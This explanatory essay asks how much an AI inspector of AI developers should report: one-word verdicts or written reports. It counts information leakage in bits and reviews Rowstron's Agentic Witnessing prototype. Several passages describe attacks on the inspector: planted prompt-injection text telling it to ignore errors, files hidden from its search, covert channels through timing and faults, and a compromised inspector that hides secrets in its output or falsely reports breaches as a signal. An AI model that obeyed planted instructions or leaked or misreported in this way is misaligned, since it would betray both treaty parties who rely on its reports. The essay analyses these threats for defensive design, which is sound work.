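# Verdicts or Written Reports: What an AI Inspector of AI Development Should Be Allowed to Say

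## What an AI inspector is and what each side fears from it

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines an AI developer's confidential material, such as source code, training data and logs of past training runs, and reports on whether the developer is keeping to agreed rules. The inspected party is the developer or the state it belongs to. The inspecting party is whoever wants to know whether the rules are being followed, such as a rival state, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Technical papers call these parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from cryptography. The inspecting party never reads the confidential material and learns only what the AI inspector reports. People who design such systems disagree about how much the inspector should report.

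Suppose two rival states agree that no developer in either country will train a large model to reason in a form people cannot read. Today's models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and the people who run them can check those steps for signs of trouble. A developer could instead train a model to carry strings of raw numbers from one step to the next, which nobody could follow. Cankaya puts such a ban first among the rules that the United States and China might adopt in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One state wants to know whether a developer in the other is keeping the rule, so an AI inspector reads that developer's training code and logs and gives an answer.

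No such agreement is in force, but the United States and China moved slightly towards one in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover shared methods of testing models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). On 20 November, Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this promise will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Without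 those details, neither side has anything to inspect.

Others want much more. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naive trust in each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, propose a coalition under US and Chinese leadership that would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. In late November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese, American and other authors, examined how the two countries might check such commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, and warned that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. *Verification for International AI Governance*,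 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, had earlier estimated that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

A similar problem arises inside a single country. Evaluators mostly get what *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) calls "black box" access. They can question a model and read its replies, but they cannot look at its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers could give them deeper access if they could control what information got out. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have run a demonstration in which the parties could inspect a piece of code and then run it on private data from several organisations. A draft treaty text, *Article IX* on the site If Anyone Builds It, would go further and station auditors inside selected high-risk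 organisations.

### Theft and the false "compliant"

Disputes over inspections are older than AI. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites, where they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026) retells the episode in *Proving the Negative* as a warning for AI.

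In the case of the banned training, the inspected party fears theft. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the inspecting state works with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. Weights run to billions of numbers, too many to smuggle out through a short answer, but a training method can be a single idea that a rival's engineers may need only a sentence to reproduce. Daley adds information that a developer might not count as a trade secret, such as how fast the state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. The rival can also store whatever it gets and analyse it years later with better AI systems.

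The inspecting party fears that the AI inspector will report "compliant" when the developer has broken the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state that holds back while its rival presses on may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can check on its rival. The developer could run the banned training in an undeclared data centre, which an inspector of the declared files would miss. The paper treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. The developer could also plant text in its code that tells the AI inspector to ignore errors (prompt injection). *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a design for an AI inspector from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, concedes that no filter can keep such text out without spoiling the inspection, because the inspector has to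 read the files. The design relies instead on a tamper-evident record that would expose the trick afterwards, but only if somebody opens the record. Even without such tricks, the AI inspector could misjudge what it reads.

The inspecting party can live with some misses. Cheaters want to stay hidden, so an inspection only has to make cheating a bad bet, and it does so when the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a fraction *p* of the developer's records breaks the rule, and the AI inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one violation is

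1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 checks and violations in 1% of the records, Cankaya's formula gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, however many records there are. This assumes that the AI inspector recognises every violation it meets. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would fall to about 78%, which should still worry a cheater. The 78% figure holds only if the misses are random. A developer that has found a blind spot can put every violation there, and then no number of checks helps. Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse in secret on a copy of the system.

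Leaks do not average out like this. Cankaya sees practically no tolerance for leakage to the inspecting party.

False alarms also do damage. A failed check may come from cheating, a hardware fault or software that misread an unusual case, and nobody can tell which from the failure alone. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse if every bug counts as a breach, and to stop deterring cheating if cheaters can always blame a bug.

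### Why an AI and not a team of people

Part of the reason for using an AI inspector is volume. Cankaya expects an inspection system between two large states to screen millions of computing jobs a day, even if it samples sparsely, and no team of people could read that much. Simple software could, but the work takes judgement. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, compares AI treaties with arms control and notes that inspectors looking for sarin ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors must ask whether a capability is dangerous. Cryptographers can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but these proofs suit exact mathematical statements, unlike claims such as "This code trains a model to reason illegibly."

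The other reason to use an AI inspector is that it can be made to forget what it saw. A human inspector who has seen a clever training method will remember it. Harack argues that engineers can write code that stores and transmits only what the job requires, and that all sides can inspect every byte of it. In Rowstron's design, the AI inspector keeps no memory between sessions. To check that a machine has been wiped, Cankaya describes filling its memory to capacity with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces back at short notice. If the machine returns them all in time and has no outside storage, it has no room left for anything it kept. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours.

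Harack's point holds best for short programs. A language model consists of numbers, and two states can confirm that they hold the same numbers but can't tell from them how the model will judge a given file. Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, asking, for instance, whether the code implemented the system in the paper. The prototype distinguished the right code from deliberately mismatched code. That is encouraging, but researchers who publish their code have little reason to deceive an inspector, unlike a state that is breaking a treaty.

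### The sealed environment

The AI inspector works in a sealed environment, a set of isolated computers that take in the developer's files and let out only the agreed output. A commercial version, called a trusted execution environment, exists in ordinary processors. It is a region of the chip that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In common designs, the chip encrypts whatever the program inside writes to memory, so even the computer's owner sees only scrambled data.

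An outsider can check which program is running there through remote attestation, which Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. As the program loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program.

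In Rowstron's design, both parties first check the AI inspector's code. Each can read the published source code, and the signed fingerprint assures each that only this code has started. The inspected party sets limits in advance, for example 40 questions in a session and 50 requests for data per question. It also hands over fingerprints of all its files so that it cannot swap one halfway through. Then the inspecting party asks its questions, the AI inspector searches and reads the files, and a simple filter outside the model releases one of four words. The prototype sent its requests to a commercial model outside the sealed environment, which no rival state would accept. Rowstron expects newer chips to let a strong model run inside it.

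Attestation shows which program started, but this is useful only to someone who knows what the program does, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Gloria Z adds that a setting left out of the fingerprint can change the program's behaviour without changing the signature.

This may be enough when a regulator inspects a company. Harack thinks current hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. The inspected party has the chips in its own building, where it can attack them physically. Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys can, in principle, forge an attestation for any program without having the chip, and the main manufacturers (AMD, Intel and Nvidia) are all American. A Chinese inspecting party would have to trust American companies. The two states could not easily design a chip together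 either. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that decades of arms-control talks never produced a chip design that both Washington and Moscow trusted.

Cankaya therefore drops the shared chip. The inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party each bring their own computers into a guarded room inside the developer's data centre. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics and can be examined by either side under a microscope, copy every input to all three sets. Each set carries out the inspection separately, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. The design is still a draft, with many open engineering questions. Requiring identical outputs also limits what an AI inspector can report, because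 three machines running different software could all arrive at "compliant" but would be unlikely to write the same explanation word for word.

### How much the AI inspector may say

Designers have three kinds of output to choose from. A verdict is one answer from a short list that the parties agreed in advance. A fixed form has several fields, and the AI inspector fills each from an agreed list or range. In a written report the AI inspector explains its finding in ordinary language and chooses the words. Suppose the inspecting party asks whether it is true that no training run in the developer's logs broke the rule on readable reasoning. The outputs (invented here) might look like this:

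| Kind of output | What leaves the sealed environment |
|---|---|
| Verdict | True |
| Fixed form | Rule broken: no. Runs examined: 41–50. Share of logs readable: over 95%. Confidence: high. |
| Written report | None of the 47 runs broke the rule. The closest case began in March. To save memory, the model in that run learned to replace long passages of its reasoning with abbreviations from a list of 4,000. The developer's monitoring software turns them back into ordinary words, and it did so accurately in all 200 passages checked. |

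An expert on the inspecting side can question the written report, for example by asking whether 200 passages are enough or whether the abbreviations could carry a second meaning. But the expert also learns from it that a rival saves memory by teaching a model to abbreviate its reasoning, and roughly how. A verdict of "true" alone gives the expert nothing to question, but it doesn't reveal the technique either. One choice among four carries at most two bits of information, while a written report can carry thousands of times as much.

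Existing proposals differ on how much an inspector may reveal. In Rowstron's proposal, the inspecting party receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without an explanation, much as some nuclear-inspection equipment shows only a pass or a fail. Cankaya would by default release only the fingerprints of the records under challenge, but would point to the suspicious records if there were a breach. Cankaya also cites an inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li on Anthropic's Claude model, that returns a verdict with a level of confidence and the signals behind it. *Article IX* calls for reports to the treaty's executive council that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

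Those who worry most about theft want the AI inspector to give a one-word verdict, while those who worry most about a false "compliant" want reasons they can examine. Daley wants the parties to be able to separate the compliance finding from everything else an inspection picks up, and the inspected party to be able to check what information has left. But Daley doubts that this settles the matter, because limits on disclosure leave doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying that led to the limits.

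## How much secret information a verdict and a written report can carry

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is what a person learns from a yes/no answer when both answers seemed equally likely. Two bits pick out one of four possibilities, three bits one of eight, and *b* bits one of 2ᵇ. A message with *N* possible versions therefore carries at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever it is about.

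Without having to trust the AI inspector, the inspected party can cap how much secret information an inspection could reveal. It only has to count the different outputs that could leave the sealed environment.

### Counting verdicts

Suppose the AI inspector gives *K* answers, each from a list of *A* possible answers. The first answer can turn out in *A* ways, each of these leaves *A* ways for the next, and so on, which makes *A*ᴷ possible series of answers. The output capacity is therefore

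log₂(*A*ᴷ) = *K* × log₂ *A*

Letting the inspecting party choose each question after seeing the previous answer doesn't raise the cap, because a different question changes what an answer means but not how many series of answers are possible. Mestel (2019) proves a general version of this in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. For systems that behave predictably, the most that can leak is the logarithm of the largest number of outputs a questioner could see while following any one strategy.

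No strategy can exceed the cap. Suppose a spy reads the answers and then guesses the secret. An outsider who has read nothing could pick one of the *A*ᴷ possible series of answers at random and make the guess the spy would have made from it. The outsider would pick the true series one time in *A*ᴷ, and so would succeed at least 1/*A*ᴷ as often as the spy. The inspection therefore multiplies the chance of guessing the secret by at most *A*ᴷ.

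Rowstron's design allows four possible answers and typically limits a session to 40 questions. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session carries at most 80 bits, or ten bytes. A small language model has about eight billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. A thief who got 80 bits a day would need more than four million years to copy them.

But a few yes/no verdicts can reveal a short secret. One is enough to tell a rival whether a developer teaches its models to abbreviate their reasoning. A rival with a list of 1,000 published training methods could find out in ten yes/no questions which one a developer uses, by asking each time whether the method is in one half of the remaining list. Rowstron points out that a questioner can extract any secret with one question per bit ("Is the first bit of the secret key 1?").

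Cryptographic keys, which are often 256 bits long, lie in between. Rowstron considers it infeasible to extract one under the cap, which is right for a single session, because leaking 80 bits leaves 176 unknown and no computer could try all the remaining keys. But four sessions can leak the whole key. In practice three are enough, because they leave only 16 bits unknown and a laptop can try 65,536 keys in a moment. An inspector that answered only "true" or "false" would leak half as much per session, so the thief would need six.

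The parties therefore need a limit for the life of the agreement as well as for each session. One 80-bit session a week comes to 4,160 bits in a year. Some inspections would also need more than 40 questions. When Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published codebases, the audits took between 23 and 54 questions each, and seven went over 40.

The inspecting party can reduce how much secret information the results could carry by asking for fewer, broader answers. If the AI inspector checks 300 records and releases a pass or fail for each, the results can carry 300 bits, whereas a single pass or fail for the whole batch can carry only one. However, a "fail" for the batch doesn't show which record caused it.

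### Counting words

A 500-word written report has about 3,000 characters, including spaces and punctuation. Most of them are predictable. After "th", for example, an English reader expects an "e" and learns little from seeing it.

Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used a guessing game to measure how predictable English is. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and, after each wrong guess, either tried again or was given the letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the volunteer got 89 right at the first attempt. Someone who would make exactly the same guesses could rebuild the passage from a record of the mistakes, so the passage contains no more information than that record. From such records, Shannon calculated that each new letter carries about one bit (between 0.6 and 1.3) once a reader has seen the previous 100.

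In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the game with four language models in place of the volunteer. With 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within Shannon's range. With more context, the text became slowly more predictable, and on ordinary web pages this continued up to about 10,000 characters.

At an estimated one bit of information per character, a 500-word report in ordinary English prose carries roughly 3,000 bits.

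The ceiling is higher. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text such as a word or part of a word. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so each token can carry up to log₂ 100,278 ≈ 16.6 bits. At four and a half characters per token, 3,000 characters make about 670 tokens, and 670 × 16.6 comes to roughly 11,000 bits. To reach this ceiling, a writer would have to be free to choose any possible sequence of tokens, and almost all sequences are gibberish.

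| Output or secret | Bits |
|---|---|
| One verdict from a list of four | 2 |
| One session of 40 verdicts | 80 |
| A cryptographic key | 256 |
| A 500-word report, as ordinary English | about 3,000 |
| A year of weekly 40-verdict sessions | 4,160 |
| A 500-word report, at the ceiling | about 11,000 |
| The weights of a small language model | 128 billion |

The inspected party can't rely on the lower figure for the report, because Shannon measured normal human writing and an AI inspector doesn't have to write that way. A 256-bit key fits into 64 characters in the usual notation for keys, which uses sixteen digits. At one bit per character, 64 characters would carry only 64 bits.

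Averages can also mislead by hiding an occasional total leak. Mestel describes a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a 256-bit key, the average leak is 32 bits, but a thief would get the complete key in one inspection out of eight. If the system instead leaked exactly 32 bits every time, the thief would still have 224 left to find.

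The ceiling holds only if the output filter counts tokens. A filter that counted characters would let more through. With the alphabet of 93 common characters that Scheibner and colleagues used, 3,000 characters can carry almost 20,000 bits. A filter that counted words would set no cap, since a "word" could be any length.

Still, a thief who received one report a day, each at the 11,000-bit ceiling, would need more than 30,000 years to collect the weights of the small model. The choice between verdicts and written reports therefore makes little difference to the safety of the weights, but it matters for secrets short enough to fit in a report, such as keys, plans and training methods.

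### Careless and deliberate leaks

Output capacity limits how much secret information the AI inspector can leak, but the actual amount depends on what the inspector writes. It can reveal a secret carelessly or deliberately.

The sample report on readable reasoning contains a careless leak. An honest AI inspector describes the closest case because an expert would want to know about it, and this reveals the trick of abbreviating a model's reasoning. The sentence that reveals it is 128 characters long and would carry about 130 bits at Shannon's rate. Two sessions of verdicts could carry that much, but an honest inspector limited to verdicts only answers what it is asked, and a rival who had never thought of the method wouldn't know to ask about it.

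Language models often include confidential facts in what they write. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. The files for each task typically held four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of the messages disclosed at least one sensitive fact. Models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed.

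This trade-off is only a tendency. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 each passed on about 95% of the necessary facts, but GPT-4.1 leaked in about half as many cases. An inspected party could therefore get some protection by insisting on a model that leaks less, but larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

Newer models also leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and calendars. The agents disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. These figures probably overstate leaks in everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage disclosure, though no task asked for the protected information. One technique was to ask for a more self-contained message, which led agents to add nearby details that the recipient did not need. An inspecting party would also want a written report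 to be self-contained, since its experts can't look up anything the report leaves out.

The agents protected some kinds of information much better than others, leaking credit-card numbers in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%. A card number is easy to recognise as a secret in any setting, whereas a preference is sensitive only in some. A training method is probably more like a preference, because nothing in the code marks it as something a rival wants. The office tasks of Fu and colleagues were closer to a test of trade secrets, since the sensitive facts included internal drafts and the price at which a company would walk away from a negotiation. But neither study tested an AI inspector, whose leak rates could be quite different.

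A deliberate leak requires a compromised AI inspector, for example one whose model or software somebody has tampered with. An official of the inspected party who reads a report before its release may catch a careless sentence, but can't rule out hidden information, because ordinary-looking text can carry it. The inspected party therefore has to assume that a compromised inspector is using its output's full capacity to carry secrets. For this reason, Cankaya wants outputs so minimal that they leave no freedom to encode anything else.

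### Silence, delay and faults

The cap holds only if the inspected party has counted everything the inspecting party can observe, including whether an answer is late or missing.

Rowstron's list of four answers already includes "unsure" and "error", so the 80 bits cover them. If the AI inspector could also refuse a question by staying silent, each question would have five possible outcomes, and the cap for 40 questions would rise to 93 bits.

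Response time can add far more. If an answer may take up to 20 minutes and the inspecting party times it to the second, it can arrive at any of 1,200 moments. That adds about ten bits to the two that the answer itself carries, so over 40 questions the cap would rise from 80 bits to almost 490. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, though the prototype doesn't do this. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

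Cankaya would have the inspected party's equipment receive each outgoing message and send it on, either in batches or at random times. The equipment converts the optical fibre's light signal into an electrical one and back, which also removes anything hidden in the light itself. Because the inspecting party doesn't trust this equipment either, its machine gets a copy of what went out and can check that the content is unchanged. Cankaya also keeps timestamps out of the messages that monitoring devices send, because nobody could verify their last digits and a device could hide information in them.

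Faults are harder to remove. In Cankaya's design, where three sets of computers must agree before a result leaves, the inspecting party could build its own set to disagree whenever the files contain a particular fact. The missing result would then reveal that fact. Cryptographers know this problem from "dual execution", a method in which two parties who distrust each other run a computation twice and compare the outcomes. *McFIL* (2023) explains that a cheat can learn one bit of the other side's secret from whether the comparison fails.

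Cankaya likewise counts one bit for each induced fault. The parties would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and would become suspicious if there were more. Cankaya does not specify the number.

One bit per fault is too low a count when faults are rare, because the choice of which result to block also carries information. If the agreement tolerates one fault in 1,000 results, a compromised machine can block any one of the 1,000 or none, which gives it 1,001 possible signals, or about ten bits. If the agreement tolerates three faults, the machine can send about 27 bits. The budget should therefore depend on the number of results as well as the number of faults.

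### Quantity and value

A cap in bits limits how much can leak, but the damage depends on what leaks. A rival could do nothing with ten bits of a model's weights, but could learn from one bit that a developer has given up on a line of research or that a suspected method works. Cankaya warns that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" when the inspecting party's own machines handle the secrets.

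Mestel cites the "miracle" theorem, which extends the cap from guessing a secret to profiting from it. Whatever value a thief attaches to different secrets, *b* bits can multiply the thief's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ. Suppose a developer uses one of five methods and a rival thinks them equally likely. The rival has a 20% chance of guessing right, and a verdict chosen from a list of four can raise that to at most 80%. But if there are only two methods, a single bit can take the rival from 50% to certainty. No useful cap can protect a secret that short, because an inspector needs at least one bit to report whether the developer complied.

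The cap does prevent bulk theft of weights, training data and large codebases, even if the AI inspector is working for the thief, because each session can leak only 80 bits. The codebases in Rowstron's test were mostly around 20 megabytes, or 160 million bits. Even if a thief could compress one to a tenth of that size, copying it would take 200,000 sessions.

To protect short secrets, the inspected party has to control which questions the AI inspector answers. Rowstron suggests that the inspected party could approve each question before the inspector sees it. But if a developer rejects the question "Do your models abbreviate their reasoning?", the rival can guess that the answer is yes. The two sides can avoid this by settling the list of questions when they negotiate the agreement, before either is considering a particular developer's files.

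## The case for verdicts without explanations

Before an inspection, a developer decides what the AI inspector may see. If the inspector will write a report, the developer has to withhold anything it couldn't accept being published. If the inspector can only pick from a short list of answers, the developer can show it everything, including unreleased research and internal messages, because the number of possible answers limits how much can leak, whatever the inspector reads. Supporters of bare verdicts see them as a trade in which the inspecting party gives up explanations for deeper access.

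With such access, an outside evaluator could send an employee to a developer's offices for a few weeks to learn how the training systems work and which questions would expose a breach. The employee could then leave an automatic check in place that reads the logs and releases one yes or no a week (52 bits a year), and return now and then to make sure that nobody has disconnected it. A regulator or an evaluator under contract could use this method, but a rival state couldn't, because its employee would go home with the secrets.

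Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argue that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to turn outsiders away, because outsiders can now get answers about an AI system without seeing inside it. In the trials they describe, though, the system's owner could veto any question. Beers and Toner want laws requiring developers to accept important research they would rather decline.

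### A language model as the trusted third party

Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal their bank balance. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed this puzzle in 1982, and cryptographers have since found ways for the two to exchange scrambled messages and learn only the answer. A friend they both trusted could do this much faster by looking at both balances and naming the richer one.

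Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the friend's job to a language model. The millionaires agree in advance on the model, the exact prompt, what each may enter (a 32-bit whole number) and what may come out (the word "first" or "second"). The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

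Cryptography is probably a better tool than a language model for comparing two numbers. The computation it needs grows with the number of elementary steps in the calculation, and comparing two numbers takes few. A language model is more useful when nobody can write the steps down, as with the question of illegible reasoning.

Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for such an environment:

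- **It keeps no memory.** The model must retain nothing from one use to the next, so that private data can't leak later.
- **Its inputs and outputs are under control.** The parties must fix what can go in and out, and must be able to check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- **The model is trustworthy and capable.** It must be good enough at the task, and behave as all the parties expect.

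Current technology meets each of these only in part. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, for example, have no mechanism to guarantee that earlier data has been erased, so operators have to use workarounds such as switching them off and on again. To show what a complete solution might look like, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a published model built directly into hardware. The parties X-ray the hardware and compare the image with the blueprints. They put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals and cut the power to reset it. They let it output only a number from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information whatever the input.

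Limiting the model to a short list of outputs greatly helps protect secrets, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. A model that can answer only "first" or "second" can still give the wrong one. Cryptographers can prove that their protocols give the right result, but Shumailov and colleagues concede that nobody can fully prove this for a language model, partly because ordinary language is too loose to define exactly what the right result would be. The inspected party therefore gets a guarantee of secrecy that it can calculate, while the inspecting party has to rely on tests of how often the model is right.

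The lack of memory also has a drawback, because a model that retains nothing between uses can't detect that someone keeps coming back. Something other than the model has to count the questions.

### Three agents and a question budget

Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing turns this idea into an inspection procedure with a limited number of questions. It uses three AI agents: a questioner on the inspecting party's computers, the AI inspector in the sealed environment, and a file agent on the inspected party's computers. The file agent lets the inspector list files, read a file and search the collection.

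The inspecting party gives its questioner a broad question, such as whether some code implements the system described in a published paper. The questioner breaks it down into narrow questions and sends them to the inspector one at a time. For each, the inspector plans a search, requests files from the file agent and chooses one of four permitted one-word answers. The questioner uses that answer to decide what to ask next. If the questioner tricks the inspector into reciting source code, the output filter blocks it.

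The inspector also records its reasons, but it encrypts them so that only the inspected party can read them.

Rowstron kept the file agent simple on purpose. The agent doesn't converse with the inspector, so the developer can influence the inspector only through the files, whose fingerprints it has already handed over. Suppose the developer plants a file with instructions to ignore errors and removes it from the search results. The instructions can work only if the inspector opens the file, but the inspector can then tell that an earlier search should have found it and end the session with "error". The questioner can also spend a question on whether the files contain such instructions.

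This check doesn't catch a developer who wants to keep the inspector from opening a file that contains the forbidden training code. The developer runs the search tool, so it could leave that file out of every result. The inspector would then have to find it in the full list of files, perhaps under a harmless name, and use one of its data requests to read it.

### Building a finding from single words

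Each answer is a single word, but the questioner writes up what it has learned, so the inspecting party ends up with several paragraphs. One of the 21 papers in Rowstron's test describes StreamBox, a system for sharing graphics chips among many small jobs. The questioner had the paper and asked about its components one by one. The code contained the name "StreamBox" and the software library that the paper mentions, but not the memory command that StreamBox is supposed to intercept or the parts that share out bandwidth. The questioner concluded that the code was probably an empty shell. A coding tool later opened the files and found no working logic in them.

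The method can also pick out a single missing part. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on the number of questions, but the code didn't yet enforce any. When Rowstron ran the system on its own code, the finding listed the limit as missing. Rowstron then used the system to check that the code and the paper matched.

Across the 21 codebases, the questioner asked an average of 38 narrow questions to answer five broad ones. The inspector made between 204 and 1,046 requests for data per audit. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model.

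The AI inspector didn't write this kind of finding, and parts of it are guesswork, even though it reads like an explanation. In the write-up on a system called BlitzScale, the questioner reports that the documentation failed a check because it was either incomplete or still in progress. The questioner had evidently put both faults into one question, and the one-word answer didn't show which was true. In the same write-up, it vouches for the project's build files without specifying whether they are for JavaScript or Python. In another case, the questioner described a project as mainly Python and missed its large set of C++ tests.

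The questioner could also learn from a published paper which components and even which figures to look for. While checking the evidence for Rowstron's own results, it confirmed that the project's files contained a running time of 3,386 seconds, a number it could read in the paper. A state that inspects a rival's training code has no such paper. The closest substitute would be a declaration in which the developer describes each training run, which the questioner could test piece by piece. The questioner would still have little chance of discovering something that neither the declaration nor the rules mention.

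### Results on 21 codebases

Rowstron audited each codebase twice, first giving the questioner the paper that belonged to the code, then a different paper chosen at random from the other 20.

| Broad question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | Codebases whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
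| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The questioner answered "no" to both questions about the paper for every mismatched paper. With the right papers, five of the 42 answers were not the expected "yes", and when Rowstron looked into them, the objections seemed correct. But this was an easy test, because a random paper describes a completely different system, whereas a developer who breaks a rule would submit code that matches its declaration almost everywhere. The system also caught a harder case, the missing question limit, but that is only one example.

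The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20%, which is true as a share of all 105 answers. The proper figure is 29%, the share of answers to these three questions.

Rowstron calls these questions subjective and judges that the answers that changed were borderline. That is fair for the question about quality and for some of the answers on completeness, because that question covers two things. Code that would run but had no record of testing could reasonably get either answer. But the question about cryptography has a right answer, and its answers were the least stable of the three. In five of the eight cases, they flipped between "yes" and "no".

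Rowstron did not repeat any audit with the same paper, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the paper and how much from chance. The difference would hardly matter to the inspected party, whose code was the same in both rounds. As a rough calculation, suppose that each question has one usual answer for each codebase, and that every audit has the same chance of departing from it. For 29% of the pairs to differ, about 17% of single answers would have to be departures. An agreement that relied on one such question every week would get about nine departures a year.

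Rowstron did not check every statement in the findings by hand. As a control, Gemini CLI, a coding tool from Google, answered the same questions with full access to the code. It agreed with all 42 answers about the right papers and disagreed with 11 of the 63 answers to broad questions. In one case, the questioner had reported that a project lacked documentation and a list of the other software it needs, and Gemini CLI found both. Three of the disagreements were about StreamBox. The questioner called StreamBox's code an empty shell in answer to the first broad question but complete in answer to the third, because it carries nothing over between them.

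In three of the 11 disagreements, both answers were "yes", but the tool rejected some of the reasons for the finding. For example, it found no test directory in a project whose finding mentioned one. Anyone who compared only the verdicts would have counted these three cases as agreement.

The control was not very independent. The tool had access to the earlier answers, and it ran on the same Gemini model as the AI inspector, so the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

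Rowstron advises readers to study the detailed findings and "not to take the final single word as the answer". The inspecting party can follow this advice and still receive only bare verdicts from the sealed environment, because its own questioner writes the details. Rowstron also suggests having the questioner give probabilities instead of a single word, which would require no extra bits either. But the questioner can be wrong about the reasons too, as the control showed, and the inspecting party can't open the files to check.

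The prototype also fell short of the design on secrecy. The test computer's processor lacked the necessary security feature, so Rowstron emulated the sealed environment. The design allows a small open model to run entirely inside that environment, but the published results come from the version that relies on a larger model outside it. Nobody has yet shown the secrecy of the small model together with the accuracy of the larger one. Over the two rounds, 13 of the 42 audits needed more than 40 questions, and the longest raised the cap from 80 bits to 108.

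### A false alarm as a signal

The cap on leakage holds whichever model is inside, so the inspecting party could bring its own model and keep the weights secret. It would then trust the model's answers, and the developer would trust the filter to limit leaks. A secret model would also be much harder to rehearse against than an open one. Shumailov and colleagues point out this weakness of open models.

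But an AI inspector could use its verdicts to send messages. Suppose the inspecting state suspects that a developer has adopted a certain training technique. It builds an AI inspector that answers honestly unless it detects the technique, in which case it falsely reports a breach. The developer appeals successfully, but the inspecting state has already learned from the report that the developer uses the technique. The output filter can't prevent this because it can't distinguish incorrect verdicts from correct ones.

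One reply is that each alarm reveals only a bit or two of information. The inspected party may accept that leak in exchange for the agreement, at least if it mainly wants to protect its weights.

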